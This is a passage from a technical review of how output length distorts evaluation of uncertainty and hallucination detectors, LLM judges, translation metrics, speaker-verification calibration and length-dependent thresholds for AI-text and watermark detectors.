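Ielanskyi and colleagues give a shorter formula, A(1 − 2p) + p, for random errors that flip each label with probability p. The two formulas agree when the classes are equally large. Random errors distort the AUROC more when one class is rare. If 90% of answers are correct and 10% of labels flip, half of the answers labeled wrong are actually correct, and an AUROC of 0.80 drops to about 0.65.

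Labeling errors that depend on length can change how scores rank. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 answers, half of them correct and half of them long, with correctness unrelated to length. If the labeler's only mistake is to mark 60% of the long correct answers as incorrect, 15% of all labels are false. A score that only distinguishes long from short answers then has an AUROC of 0.66. A detector that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 gets 0.65, so it ranks below the length score, which contains no information about correctness.

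Collecting more answers would not fix this distortion. The measured AUROC is too high if the labeler tends to accept wrong answers that the detector scores as reliable or reject correct ones that it scores as unreliable, and too low in the opposite case. Length is only one possible cause of this link between labeling errors and the detector's score. Santilli and colleagues point out that unusual words could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

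Inaccurate labelers change rankings in practice. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared seven uncertainty methods, which estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. When the least accurate automated judges supplied the labels, the worst method ranked between second and fourth.

### Length baselines under different labels

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They varied only how answers were labeled for correctness, using seven labeling methods called correctness functions. Some count shared words, as ROUGE does, and others compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Two use language models as judges: AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5 72B, which they prompted to check whether the answer matched the reference.

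Token count and character count were competitive detectors under the word-overlap and embedding labels but ranked last under the judges' labels. The ranks of perplexity and of the probability of the whole answer also changed a lot, as expected for scores that vary with length.

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four annotators check each of 450 answers. The two judges agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains in the same order. Extra words cannot lower this score, but a model could exploit it by listing several guesses. All 450 answers came from one model, so the check provides little evidence of how the judges handle other models' style or length.

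*The Illusion of Progress* found similar effects when it replaced ROUGE labels with labels from a judge, GPT-4o mini. On one question set, the AUROC of perplexity for a Mistral model fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number; the drop is 31% of the original AUROC. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers added no information, but after four repetitions the measured AUROC on the same question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

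However, length remained a good predictor under the judge's labels. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for a Llama model and 0.713 for Mistral. For Mistral, this beat every published or adapted detector in the comparison except one of the five, semantic entropy (0.732), which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, with results averaged over several judges, answer length ranked in the top three of 14 methods 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for perplexity. When they chose the labels that most favored length, it ranked in the top three 56% of the time.

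Different prompts may explain much of the disagreement between *The Illusion of Progress* and Santilli and colleagues. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for concise answers and counted refusals as false statements. A refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so length could separate true from false answers even if the judge is unbiased.

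Accurate labels can also favor length, because many benchmarks mark a whole answer as false if any claim in it is false. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, 27% of answers with three claims will be marked false, compared with 88% of answers with 20 claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar range on one dataset, where 27% of the shortest fifth of responses were false, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, a statistical model using only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the X-ray model's confidence and two other features raised it only to 0.858. Length is a legitimate warning sign in such data, but it can't identify which claim is false, and labeling each claim separately would remove much of its advantage.

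### Do model judges prefer long answers?

A language model judge is a good remedy only if its errors do not depend on length. A judge that is too lenient toward long answers would make length-based detectors look worse than they are, whereas ROUGE makes them look better. Such leniency could partly explain why length ranks low in Santilli and colleagues' results.

The best-known early evidence comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. They fitted a regression that predicts the verdict from the competing models, the instruction's difficulty and the difference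 in length, and set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9–51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

That correction needs both short and long answers from every model, because otherwise the regression cannot separate a model's quality from its usual length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Agreement with human votes is also an imperfect test, since people may prefer long answers too.

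More recent findings differ on whether the problem persists. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Five judges appear in both studies.

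| Judge | Soumik: bias toward the longer answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Soumik's test is more direct because it varies length while trying to keep quality constant. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not. The correlations on MT-Bench are suspiciously small. If the calculation used all 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically produce values around 0.02 by chance. The way the researchers combined the two presentation orders may have canceled out a real effect. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their one prompt and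 one measure.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and winners and losers differed by an average of 13 to 14 words. The researchers then had the summarizing models revise their summaries to about 10% of each article's length. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can cover more of the article, but the study had no human labels to test this.

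These studies asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas a judge in a detection benchmark usually checks one answer against a reference. There is less evidence on judges that assess one item at a time, but it suggests some sensitivity to length. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges of search results reacted to a passage's length even when its meaning stayed the same. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, a separate judge model's errors had a correlation of 0.173 with length, while the errors of the paper's own detector had a correlation of at most 0.091 with any feature examined. The 0.173 correlation is weak, but it could still change the order of detectors with similar AUROCs.

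Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little further. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Averaging therefore won't correct a bias toward long answers if every judge has it.

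### Length bias in translation metrics

Translation evaluations use automatic quality metrics where question-answering evaluations use correctness labels. Vashurin and colleagues measured translation quality with three such metrics, COMET, XCOMET and MetricX. They found that quality barely varied with length and concluded that the metrics were effectively independent of length.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, reached a different conclusion using professionally edited translations, which they treated as free of errors. They made passages of one to five consecutive segments from the same document. Six metrics that work without a reference translation all scored the five-segment passages lower than single segments in all ten languages. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and 5.4 to 13.5 for a judge based on Qwen3 8B.

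A metric with a length bias could still give flat scores across lengths on ordinary translations, because true quality might change with length and offset the bias. The two studies also tested different conditions. Vashurin and colleagues used test sets with reference translations and mostly short texts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used longer passages and found that giving the metric a reference reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

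A second experiment compared short and long translations of the same text. In each of the 1,759 pairs kept, two professional annotators had agreed that the versions were equally good. MetricX-24 gave the better score to the shorter version in 56.4% of cases when translating from English and 51.9% when translating into it. For a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were only 40.6% and 42.2%, so it tended to favor the longer version. A metric can therefore penalize additional correct content and still favor the longer of two translations of the same content.

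Zhang, Xu and colleagues trace the length penalty in MetricX-24 to its training data. In that data, the human score is a sum of penalties for errors, and long texts without errors are rare. Larger versions of the model were no less biased in the comparison of paired translations. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty for passages longer than three segments.

In tests of uncertainty scores, a metric that penalizes length would favor summed scores, which rise with length, over perplexity, which tends to fall.

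### What to ask of a published AUROC

A published AUROC should come with the AUROC of length alone, computed on the same labels. If length's rank among the scores changes greatly under a different labeling method, at least one of the two methods probably has a length bias. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, reports the length baseline. Answer length had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 on three models, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for semantic entropy.

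The baseline cannot distinguish informative length from biased labels, so people also need to check a random sample of the labels. Overall agreement with humans isn't enough, because a labeler that is right 90% of the time could make all its mistakes on long answers. The report should give the share of correct answers marked wrong, and of wrong answers marked correct, separately for short and long answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a similar measure for judges that choose between two answers. It takes the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better and subtracts its accuracy when the shorter answer is better.

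The choice of judge and its exact prompt also matter. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the prompt mainly reduced false positives for the commercial judges it tested. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model used as both the judge and part of the detector is likely to make related errors in the two roles.

The most useful addition is a comparison among answers of equal length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched true and false answers by length, after which length alone had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Matching helps even if the labels are biased, because label errors caused by length act like random errors among answers of the same length. In the example with 1,000 answers, the detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.70 among short answers and about 0.63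 among long ones, while length scores 0.5 in both groups. The detector's AUROC is still too low for long answers, but it is now higher than that of length.

Some tasks avoid the labeling problem because a program can check correctness exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues use programming problems with automated tests, and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) generates tasks with known answers. Length can still predict errors on these tasks, so the comparison at equal length is necessary even when the AUROC is high.

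## Removing the length trend from a score

Comparing detectors on inputs of equal length shows how well they work, but an operator has to score inputs of every length. Regression lets the operator adjust those scores for length without choosing a divisor in advance. The operator measures how the average score changes with length, then judges each input by its residual, the difference between its score and the average for its length.

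### Subtracting the expected score

UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the method that Vashurin and colleagues propose, fits a straight line. They record the uncertainty score u and the length n of many model outputs and fit

û(n) = αn + β.

The corrected score of a new output is then

u − û(n).

Fitting the line requires no labels. Suppose the fitted line is 0.4n + 2, where n is the number of tokens in the output. An output of 50 tokens with a score of 30 is 8 above the expected 22. An output of 100 tokens with a score of 40 is 2 below the expected 42. The longer output therefore has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score.

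Subtracting the whole trend makes sense only if quality doesn't vary with length. Where it does, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to the quality of labeled outputs,

q̂(n) = δn + γ,

and use

u − û(n) − q̂(n).

If quality falls with length, subtracting q̂(n) gives longer outputs a higher uncertainty again. The two lines need comparable units because accuracy runs from 0 to 1, while a summed log-probability can run into the hundreds. Without rescaling, subtracting q̂(n) would barely change the score.

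Scores that already divide by length need the correction too. Across eight translation test sets and three models, average token entropy and perplexity both fell with length in all 24 combinations, although two of the perplexity trends were not statistically significant. On one-sentence news summaries, dividing by length made the length trend steeper. For Llama, the slope on normalized scales was 0.14 for the summed score and −0.26 for perplexity.

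Vashurin and colleagues measured the benefit of correction with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on the average quality of the outputs that remain as the most uncertain ones are discarded first. Discarding outputs in a random order gives a ratio of 0, and a perfect order gives 1. The table shows the average change in the ratio after correction.

| Score | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | Summaries | Math problems |
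|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Average token entropy | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The correction helps most where the raw score had a strong trend in the wrong direction. For Llama's Finnish–English translations, it raised the ratio of the summed score from 0.19 to 0.47 under COMET. Word overlap between sampled answers had only a weak trend, and correcting it sometimes made it worse.

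The results on math problems mix two effects, because the correction also adds back the trend in accuracy. The corrected score therefore includes a prediction of errors from length, learned from labels that raw perplexity does not use. For Llama, this changed perplexity's slope from −0.11 to about +0.28. The summed score already rose with length, so its slope only dropped from 0.42 to the same 0.28, which probably explains why it gained nothing. Vashurin and colleagues give no length-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.09 gain comes from length.

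Their choice of the simpler formula for translation is also less well supported than it looks. They describe translation quality as largely independent of length, but 45 of the 72 quality trends they report are statistically significant, though mostly small. In Finnish–English, quality as measured by XCOMET rose with length for all three models. Correcting the average token entropy there lowered the ratio by 0.02 or 0.03, perhaps because part of the entropy's fall with length reflected the higher quality of longer translations. This can't be the whole explanation, since quality also rose with length in the 2019 Russian–English set, where the same correction raised Llama's ratio from 0.32 to 0.51.

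The metric's length bias is another problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues define this bias as the average difference between predicted and true quality at a given length. Regressing a metric's scores on length fits the sum of the true trend and the bias, and cannot separate them. If a metric penalizes long translations, adding its trend back to the uncertainty score would build that penalty into the detector.

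### Correcting the spread

Residuals have the same average at every length, but their spread still varies with length. Suppose that the mean token score of harmless text has a standard deviation of 2/√n, where n is the number of tokens. At 400 tokens this is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1645 on the residual flags 5% of harmless texts if the scores are normally distributed. At 25 tokens the standard deviation is 0.4, and the same threshold flags 34%.

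Dividing the residual by the standard deviation at that length fixes this:

z = (s − m(n)) / σ(n),

where m(n) and σ(n) are the average and standard deviation of harmless scores at length n. A threshold of 1.645 on z then flags 5% at every length.

| Tokens | Standard deviation | Flagged by residual above 0.1645 | Flagged by z above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 21% | 5% |
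| 400 | 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 5% |

A threshold on the plain residual also misses many long harmful texts that a threshold on the standardized residual would catch. If harmful texts of 1,600 tokens score 0.15 higher on average than harmless texts of the same length, with the same spread, the plain residual catches 39% of them and the standardized residual catches 91%.

The square-root rule is only approximate, so the operator should estimate σ(n) from data, for instance by then regressing the squared residuals on length. In Janga and Zhan's GPT-2 scores, the spread shrank more slowly with length than the rule predicts. It still shrank enough that a residual threshold that flagged 5% of their 200-token human passages would flag about 31% of the 10-token ones, if the residuals are normally distributed.

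The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters more at lower false-positive rates. If token scores are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the standardized mean of 25 tokens exceeds 1.645 about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give about 0.37%. The alternative is to replace the normal distribution with the share of harmless texts of similar length that score lower. This requires many more harmless texts at each length, particularly for low false-positive rates.

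### Duration in speaker verification

Researchers in speaker verification have made similar corrections for over a decade. Their systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person by computing a similarity score, which shifts with the duration of the recordings. Calibration then converts the score into a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the speakers are the same than if they are different. In *Quality Measure Functions for Calibration of Speaker Recognition Systems*, Mandasari, Saeidi and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a term for duration, the quality measure function, to this conversion.

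The term can be very simple. Khosravani, Glackin and colleagues (2016), in *The Intelligent Voice 2016 Speaker Recognition System*, used

−0.2√t,

where t is the duration of the test recording in seconds. They chose it after measuring how the best threshold moved with duration. Their test recordings contained 9 to 60 seconds of speech, so the term ranged from −0.6 to −1.55. The equal error rate of their combined system was 16.04% with the term and 17.03% without it.

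Later systems learn the weight of duration from data. Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020), in *The IDLab VoxSRC-20 Submission*, used logistic regression to fit

l = w·s + v·q + b,

where s is the similarity score and q a measure of quality such as duration. Without q, calibration cannot change the equal error rate, because it rescales all scores without changing their order. With q, a fixed threshold on l amounts to a threshold on s that moves in a straight line with duration.

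Thienpondt and colleagues used the shorter and the longer duration of each pair of recordings as separate terms, since the worse recording may limit the comparison. This reduced the equal error rate from 2.89% to 2.68% on the validation set of the 2020 speaker recognition challenge they had entered. Duration evidently still affected their scores after another kind of standardization, which compares each recording with many other speakers, subtracts the average of those scores and divides by their standard deviation.

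An added term shifts the score by the same amount whether it is high or low. It therefore resembles the plain residual and leaves differences in spread uncorrected. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) describes a more flexible calibration,

l = α(d)·s + β(d),

in which both the multiplier and the offset depend on the durations d. Cumani and Sarni (2023), in *The distributions of uncalibrated speaker verification scores*, go further and model how the two distributions of scores, for same and different speakers, change with duration. The calibrated score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. They report better calibration and accuracy than with added quality terms.

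The simpler method is still in use. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, fitted a logistic regression on the score and each voice sample's log duration, signal-to-noise ratio and embedding magnitude. The equal error rate fell from 2.96% to 2.46% on languages in the challenge's training set and from 5.02% to 4.45% on other languages. They added all the terms at once, so duration's share of the improvement is unknown.

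Duration is only a rough guide to how much evidence a recording contains. *Quality Measures for Speaker Verification with Short Utterances* (Poddar, Sahidullah and Saha, 2019) points out that duration terms may not help when all recordings are equally long, and that they don't account for noise or the variety of speech sounds. The same should hold for text. A thousand tokens of a repeated phrase contain much less evidence than a thousand tokens of ordinary prose, but a length-based correction treats them alike.

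### Measuring performance with a corrected threshold

An ordinary ROC curve shows the recall at each false-positive rate as a single threshold moves over all the scores. If scores drift with length, that curve describes a detector that nobody should use after making a length correction. Medical statisticians had the same problem with tests whose results depend on a patient's age or on the clinic that ran them. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed a curve that allows the threshold to vary with such a variable, or covariate. For length, it is

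AROC(f) = P(1 − Fₙ(s) ≤ f),

where s is the score of a random positive item, n its length, and Fₙ(s) the share of negative items of that length with lower scores. AROC(f) is therefore the recall when the threshold at each length gives a false-positive rate of f.

The ordinary AUROC can overstate or understate how well a score separates harmful from harmless texts of the same length. Suppose harmless texts average 0 when short and 2 when long, harmful texts average 1 point higher at each length, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and length. The AUROC is 0.76 at either length, so the covariate-adjusted AUROC is also 0.76, whatever the mix of lengths. The ordinary AUROC is 0.88 if 80% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless texts are long. It falls to 0.69 if half of each class is long, because the variation in scores with length acts as noise. If 20% of harmful texts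 and 80% of harmless texts are long, it is 0.44, which is worse than chance.

*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) estimates the adjusted ROC curve in two steps. The first step models the distribution of negatives' scores at each length, for example with a linear regression whose residuals are divided by their standard deviation. The second finds each positive item's percentile among negatives of the same length. The average percentile is the adjusted AUROC, the probability that a positive item scores higher than a negative one of the same length. The standardized score z makes the same adjustment when the detector is in use. If z has the same distribution among negatives of every length, its ordinary ROC curve is the adjusted curve.

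Janes and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a chosen false-positive rate, because AUROC measures how well a score picks the positive item out of a pair, and nobody using a test has to do that. In their example of a newborn hearing test, the AUROC adjusted for age and gender was 0.63. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the test detected 35% of impaired ears.

The adjusted curve averages the curves at each length, weighted by how common each length is among the positives, so it can hide large differences between lengths. If recall is 20% on short texts and 90% on long ones, the average is 76% when four-fifths of the positives are long and 34% when one-fifth are. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) therefore recommends the adjusted curve only when the covariate shifts the scores without changing the test's accuracy, and separate curves otherwise. Text detectors nearly always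 need separate curves because longer texts usually provide more evidence.

*A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) gives a test of whether the adjusted and ordinary curves differ by more than chance. The two can differ even if accuracy is the same at every length, as in the example above. In that case, *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes a software package for these methods, recommends the adjusted curve.

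### Which texts to fit the trend on

Janes and colleagues fit the trend on negatives only, and a monitor should too. Suppose harmless texts average 0 and harmful ones average 1 at every length, but harmful texts make up 10% of the data at 100 tokens and 90% at 1,000. There is no length trend to remove, but a regression on the combined data gives an average score that rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Subtracting that trend leaves the long harmful texts with 0.1 and the short harmless ones with −0.1, so the typical difference between harmful and harmless texts shrinks from 1 to 0.2.

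If the data contain labeled examples of both classes, the regression can include the label as another variable. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* did this with blood-test results from 9,457 men without prostate cancer and 1,830 with it. Age and body mass index are associated with cancer, and including cancer status kept that association from biasing their estimated effects on the test result. This approach normally assumes that the trend has the same slope in both classes, which would be wrong for a score that separates the classes better on longer texts.

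In its basic form, UNCERTAINTY-LINE has no labels, so it fits its line to all outputs, correct or not. For a monitor, unlabeled traffic is often good enough. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the harmful ones can hardly move the line unless they are concentrated at lengths with little other traffic.

### Curved trends and unseen lengths

A straight line can be very inaccurate outside the lengths used to fit it. A line through Janga and Zhan's average log-probabilities for human text at 10 and 200 tokens reaches zero at about 525 tokens and predicts positive values beyond that, which are impossible for an average log-probability. If a detector treats high probability as a sign of machine writing, the expected score for these longer texts would be so high that no machine-written text could exceed it. A line fitted to the logarithm of length is much better, but it also reaches zero,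 at about 34,000 tokens.

Vashurin and colleagues compared straight-line and curved fits to the length trend on Llama's translations. For the summed score, correcting with a quadratic raised the average prediction-rejection ratio under COMET from 0.37 to 0.49, slightly better than the line's 0.46. For average token entropy, the line and a cubic both reached 0.55, but the quadratic reached only 0.48, possibly because a parabola must reverse direction, whereas the real trend flattens out. The researchers conclude that a line is a reasonable first correction, but warn that it may fail on dialogue and multi-step reasoning.

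More flexible models let the data determine the shape of the length trend. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) models the whole distribution of negative scores with splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces), so the distribution's spread and shape can change with length as well as its average. *ROC Analysis with Covariate Adjustment Using Neural Network Models* (2025) uses neural networks for the same purpose. Neither method provides information about lengths missing from the data.

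To avoid extrapolating the correction to unusually long recordings, Thienpondt and colleagues suggest capping duration at a maximum, so that any longer recording gets the same adjustment as one at the maximum. They also built their calibration data to cover the range of durations, with 10,000 pairs of each kind: both recordings short, both long, and one of each. The cap prevents extreme corrections, but the false-positive rate for recordings longer than the cap still has to be measured.

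### When length is informative

A correction fitted only on harmless texts removes the length trend among them and is unaffected by how common harm is at each length. A logistic regression that includes length learns from both classes, so if harmful conversations in the training data tend to be longer, it also treats length itself as evidence of harm. Speaker verification researchers can easily avoid this because they choose which recordings to pair, and can give matching and non-matching pairs the same durations. To avoid it when training a monitor on collected conversations, developers would first have to match or reweight the harmful and harmless ones by length.

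Braun and colleagues found that controlling for length reduced the AUROC of length as a predictor of errors from 68.6% to 52.4%. Their detector lost only 1.8 points, so most of what it measured was separate from length. A full correction might remove most of a weaker score's predictive value on that task.

*UMAS* (2026), which presents an uncertainty score for systems of several language models working together, includes two checks that are useful after any length correction. The first computes the AUROC within each quarter of the length distribution. Length alone still had an AUROC of 56.04% within quarters, compared with 66.28% overall, so quarters are too wide to remove its effect completely. The second fits a logistic regression of correctness on length and measures how much the AUROC rises when the score is added. The UMAS score added 5.56 points on average, and the gain was significant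 in 14 of 20 settings.

If length does help, an operator can keep the standardized score and the length as separate inputs to the final decision. The operator can then drop or refit the length term for a new data source without changing the rest of the detector.

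## Setting thresholds by length in AI-text detection

Detectors of AI-written text usually apply one threshold to texts of all lengths. A threshold that suits articles may flag far too many short comments or almost none, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. An operator can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths instead of correcting the score for length by regression. Whether short texts need a stricter or a looser threshold depends on how the detector combines its token scores.

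### Which scores are averages and which are sums

The simplest detectors average a score over tokens. The log-likelihood detector averages the tokens' log-probabilities, and the result tends to be higher for machine-written text. The log-rank detector ranks the vocabulary by probability at each position and averages the logarithm of the actual token's rank. Machine-written text contains more top-ranked tokens, which lowers this average, so researchers usually reverse the sign so that a high score suggests machine-written text.

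*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) scores a text by dividing its average negative log-probability under one model by the average cross-entropy between two related models' predictions. The cross-entropy indicates how hard the text would be for any model to predict. In one example, GPT-4 wrote about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The odd subject gave the text a high perplexity, which suggests human writing, but it also made the models' predictions uncertain, so the ratio was only 0.73. Binoculars classifies any text with a ratio below 0.901 as machine-written, whatever its length.

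Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), is a standardized sum:

(log p(x) − μ̃) / σ̃.

Here log p(x) is the text's log-likelihood, summed over its tokens. The other two terms are the mean and standard deviation this sum would have if the model resampled the token at each position, keeping the original text before it. In Bao and colleagues' tests, human texts scored around 0 and machine-written ones around 3. As with other standardized sums, the score of machine-written text should grow roughly with √n, where n is the number of tokens. Machine-written text that scores 3 at 200 tokens would then score about 1.5 at 50.

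A watermark gives the detector something to count. In the scheme of *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the generating system uses the previous token to select a pseudorandom share γ of the vocabulary, the green list, and makes those tokens more probable. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens G in the text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) writes the test statistic as

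z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

In human text, the expected share of green tokens is γ at every length, so the operator can calculate the false-positive rate without collecting human texts. A threshold of z = 4 gives about 3 false positives per 100,000 texts. If γ is 0.5 and every token is green, z equals √n and reaches 4 at 16 tokens. If 60% of the tokens are green, z is 0.2√n and reaches 4 at 400 tokens.

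The calculated false-positive rate relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor for short texts. For example, if γ is 0.25, a 16-token text exceeds the threshold of 4 when at least 11 tokens are green. If tokens are independent, the binomial probability of this for human text is about 29 in 100,000, nine times the intended rate. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's measured false-positive rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. An operator can avoid the approximation error by using the binomial distribution directly.

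### How a fixed threshold drifts

Janga and Zhan derive what happens when a detector that averages over tokens applies a threshold from long texts to short ones. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of human token scores. The average of n tokens then has a standard deviation of σ₀/√(ρn), where ρ corrects for the dependence between neighboring tokens. The threshold that gives a false-positive rate of α at length n₀ is

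τ = μ₀ + cσ₀/√(ρn₀),

where c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At another length n, this threshold lies (τ − μ₀)√(ρn)/σ₀ standard deviations above the human average. After substituting for τ, both σ₀ and ρ cancel, and the false-positive rate is

1 − Φ(c√(n/n₀)).

For a threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate, c is 2.326. At half the calibration length, c√(n/n₀) falls to 1.645 and the false-positive rate rises to 5.0%. At a quarter of the length, the rate is 12.2%. At twice the length, it is 0.05%, so the threshold is much stricter than a 1% rate requires.

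In Janga and Zhan's simulation, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens flagged 29.5% of 10-token human texts, close to the predicted 30.1%. Recall at the same threshold changed little, from 61.0% at 200 tokens to 52.5% at 10, so anyone who checked only recall would conclude that the detector works almost as well on 10 tokens as on 200.

The formula assumes that the human average is the same at every length. If it changes, the expression inside Φ becomes

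c√(n/n₀) + √(ρn)(μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n))/σ₀.

If short human texts have a lower average than long ones, the added term is positive and reduces the false-positive rate.

Janga and Zhan then tested three real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, all cut to their first n tokens. The table shows the false-positive rates when the threshold is set to give a 5% rate at 200 tokens. The rates in the bottom row differ from 5% because the threshold was set on different passages.

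| Tokens | Formula, stable average | Binoculars | Log-rank | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.6% | 29.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 30.1% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 26.2% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 20.5% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 12.2% | 19.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 5.8% |

The detectors err in opposite directions because Binoculars has a stable human average, while the average log-probability of human text is about 2 lower at 10 tokens than at 200. For Binoculars, only the spread changes, so more short human texts cross the threshold. For log-likelihood, the threshold at 200 tokens is about −2.77, which is 2.71, or about two standard deviations, above the average for 10-token human passages. Assuming a normal distribution, the expected false-positive rate is about 2.4%. By the same calculation, the threshold would catch only about 1.2% of the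 10-token machine passages, a problem that an operator who monitored only false positives would miss.

The false-positive rate of Binoculars was higher at 100 tokens than at 50, which is inconsistent with the formula. The threshold was set on the 200-token passages. Few news articles were long enough for that set, so they made up 2.5% of its human passages instead of a third. This difference in the mix of texts could explain part of the excess at 100 tokens.

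Binoculars' published threshold would also have been unusable on these passages. The human passages scored 0.899 on average, just below the cutoff of 0.901, so the detector would have labeled roughly half of them machine-written. Janga and Zhan may have computed the score slightly differently from Hans and colleagues, but an operator could easily do the same. A published threshold needs testing on human-written texts from the setting where it will be used, even before accounting for length.

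### How much text a detector needs

A separate threshold for each length can fix the false-positive rate, but it cannot add evidence. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of machine token scores. For a given recall, the threshold has to lie at least d standard deviations below the machine average, where d is 0.84 for a recall of 80%. This requires

μ₀ + cσ₀/√(ρn) ≤ μ₁ − dσ₁/√(ρn),

and solving for n gives Janga and Zhan's minimum length:

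n ≥ (1/ρ) × ((cσ₀ + dσ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))².

The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between human and machine tokens. In the simulation, the separation was a quarter of a standard deviation and ρ was 0.54, so 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate required 298 tokens. Allowing 5% false positives would reduce this to about 184 tokens, and allowing only 0.1% would raise it to about 459. If a new language model halved the separation, the required length at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 298 tokens to almost 1,200.

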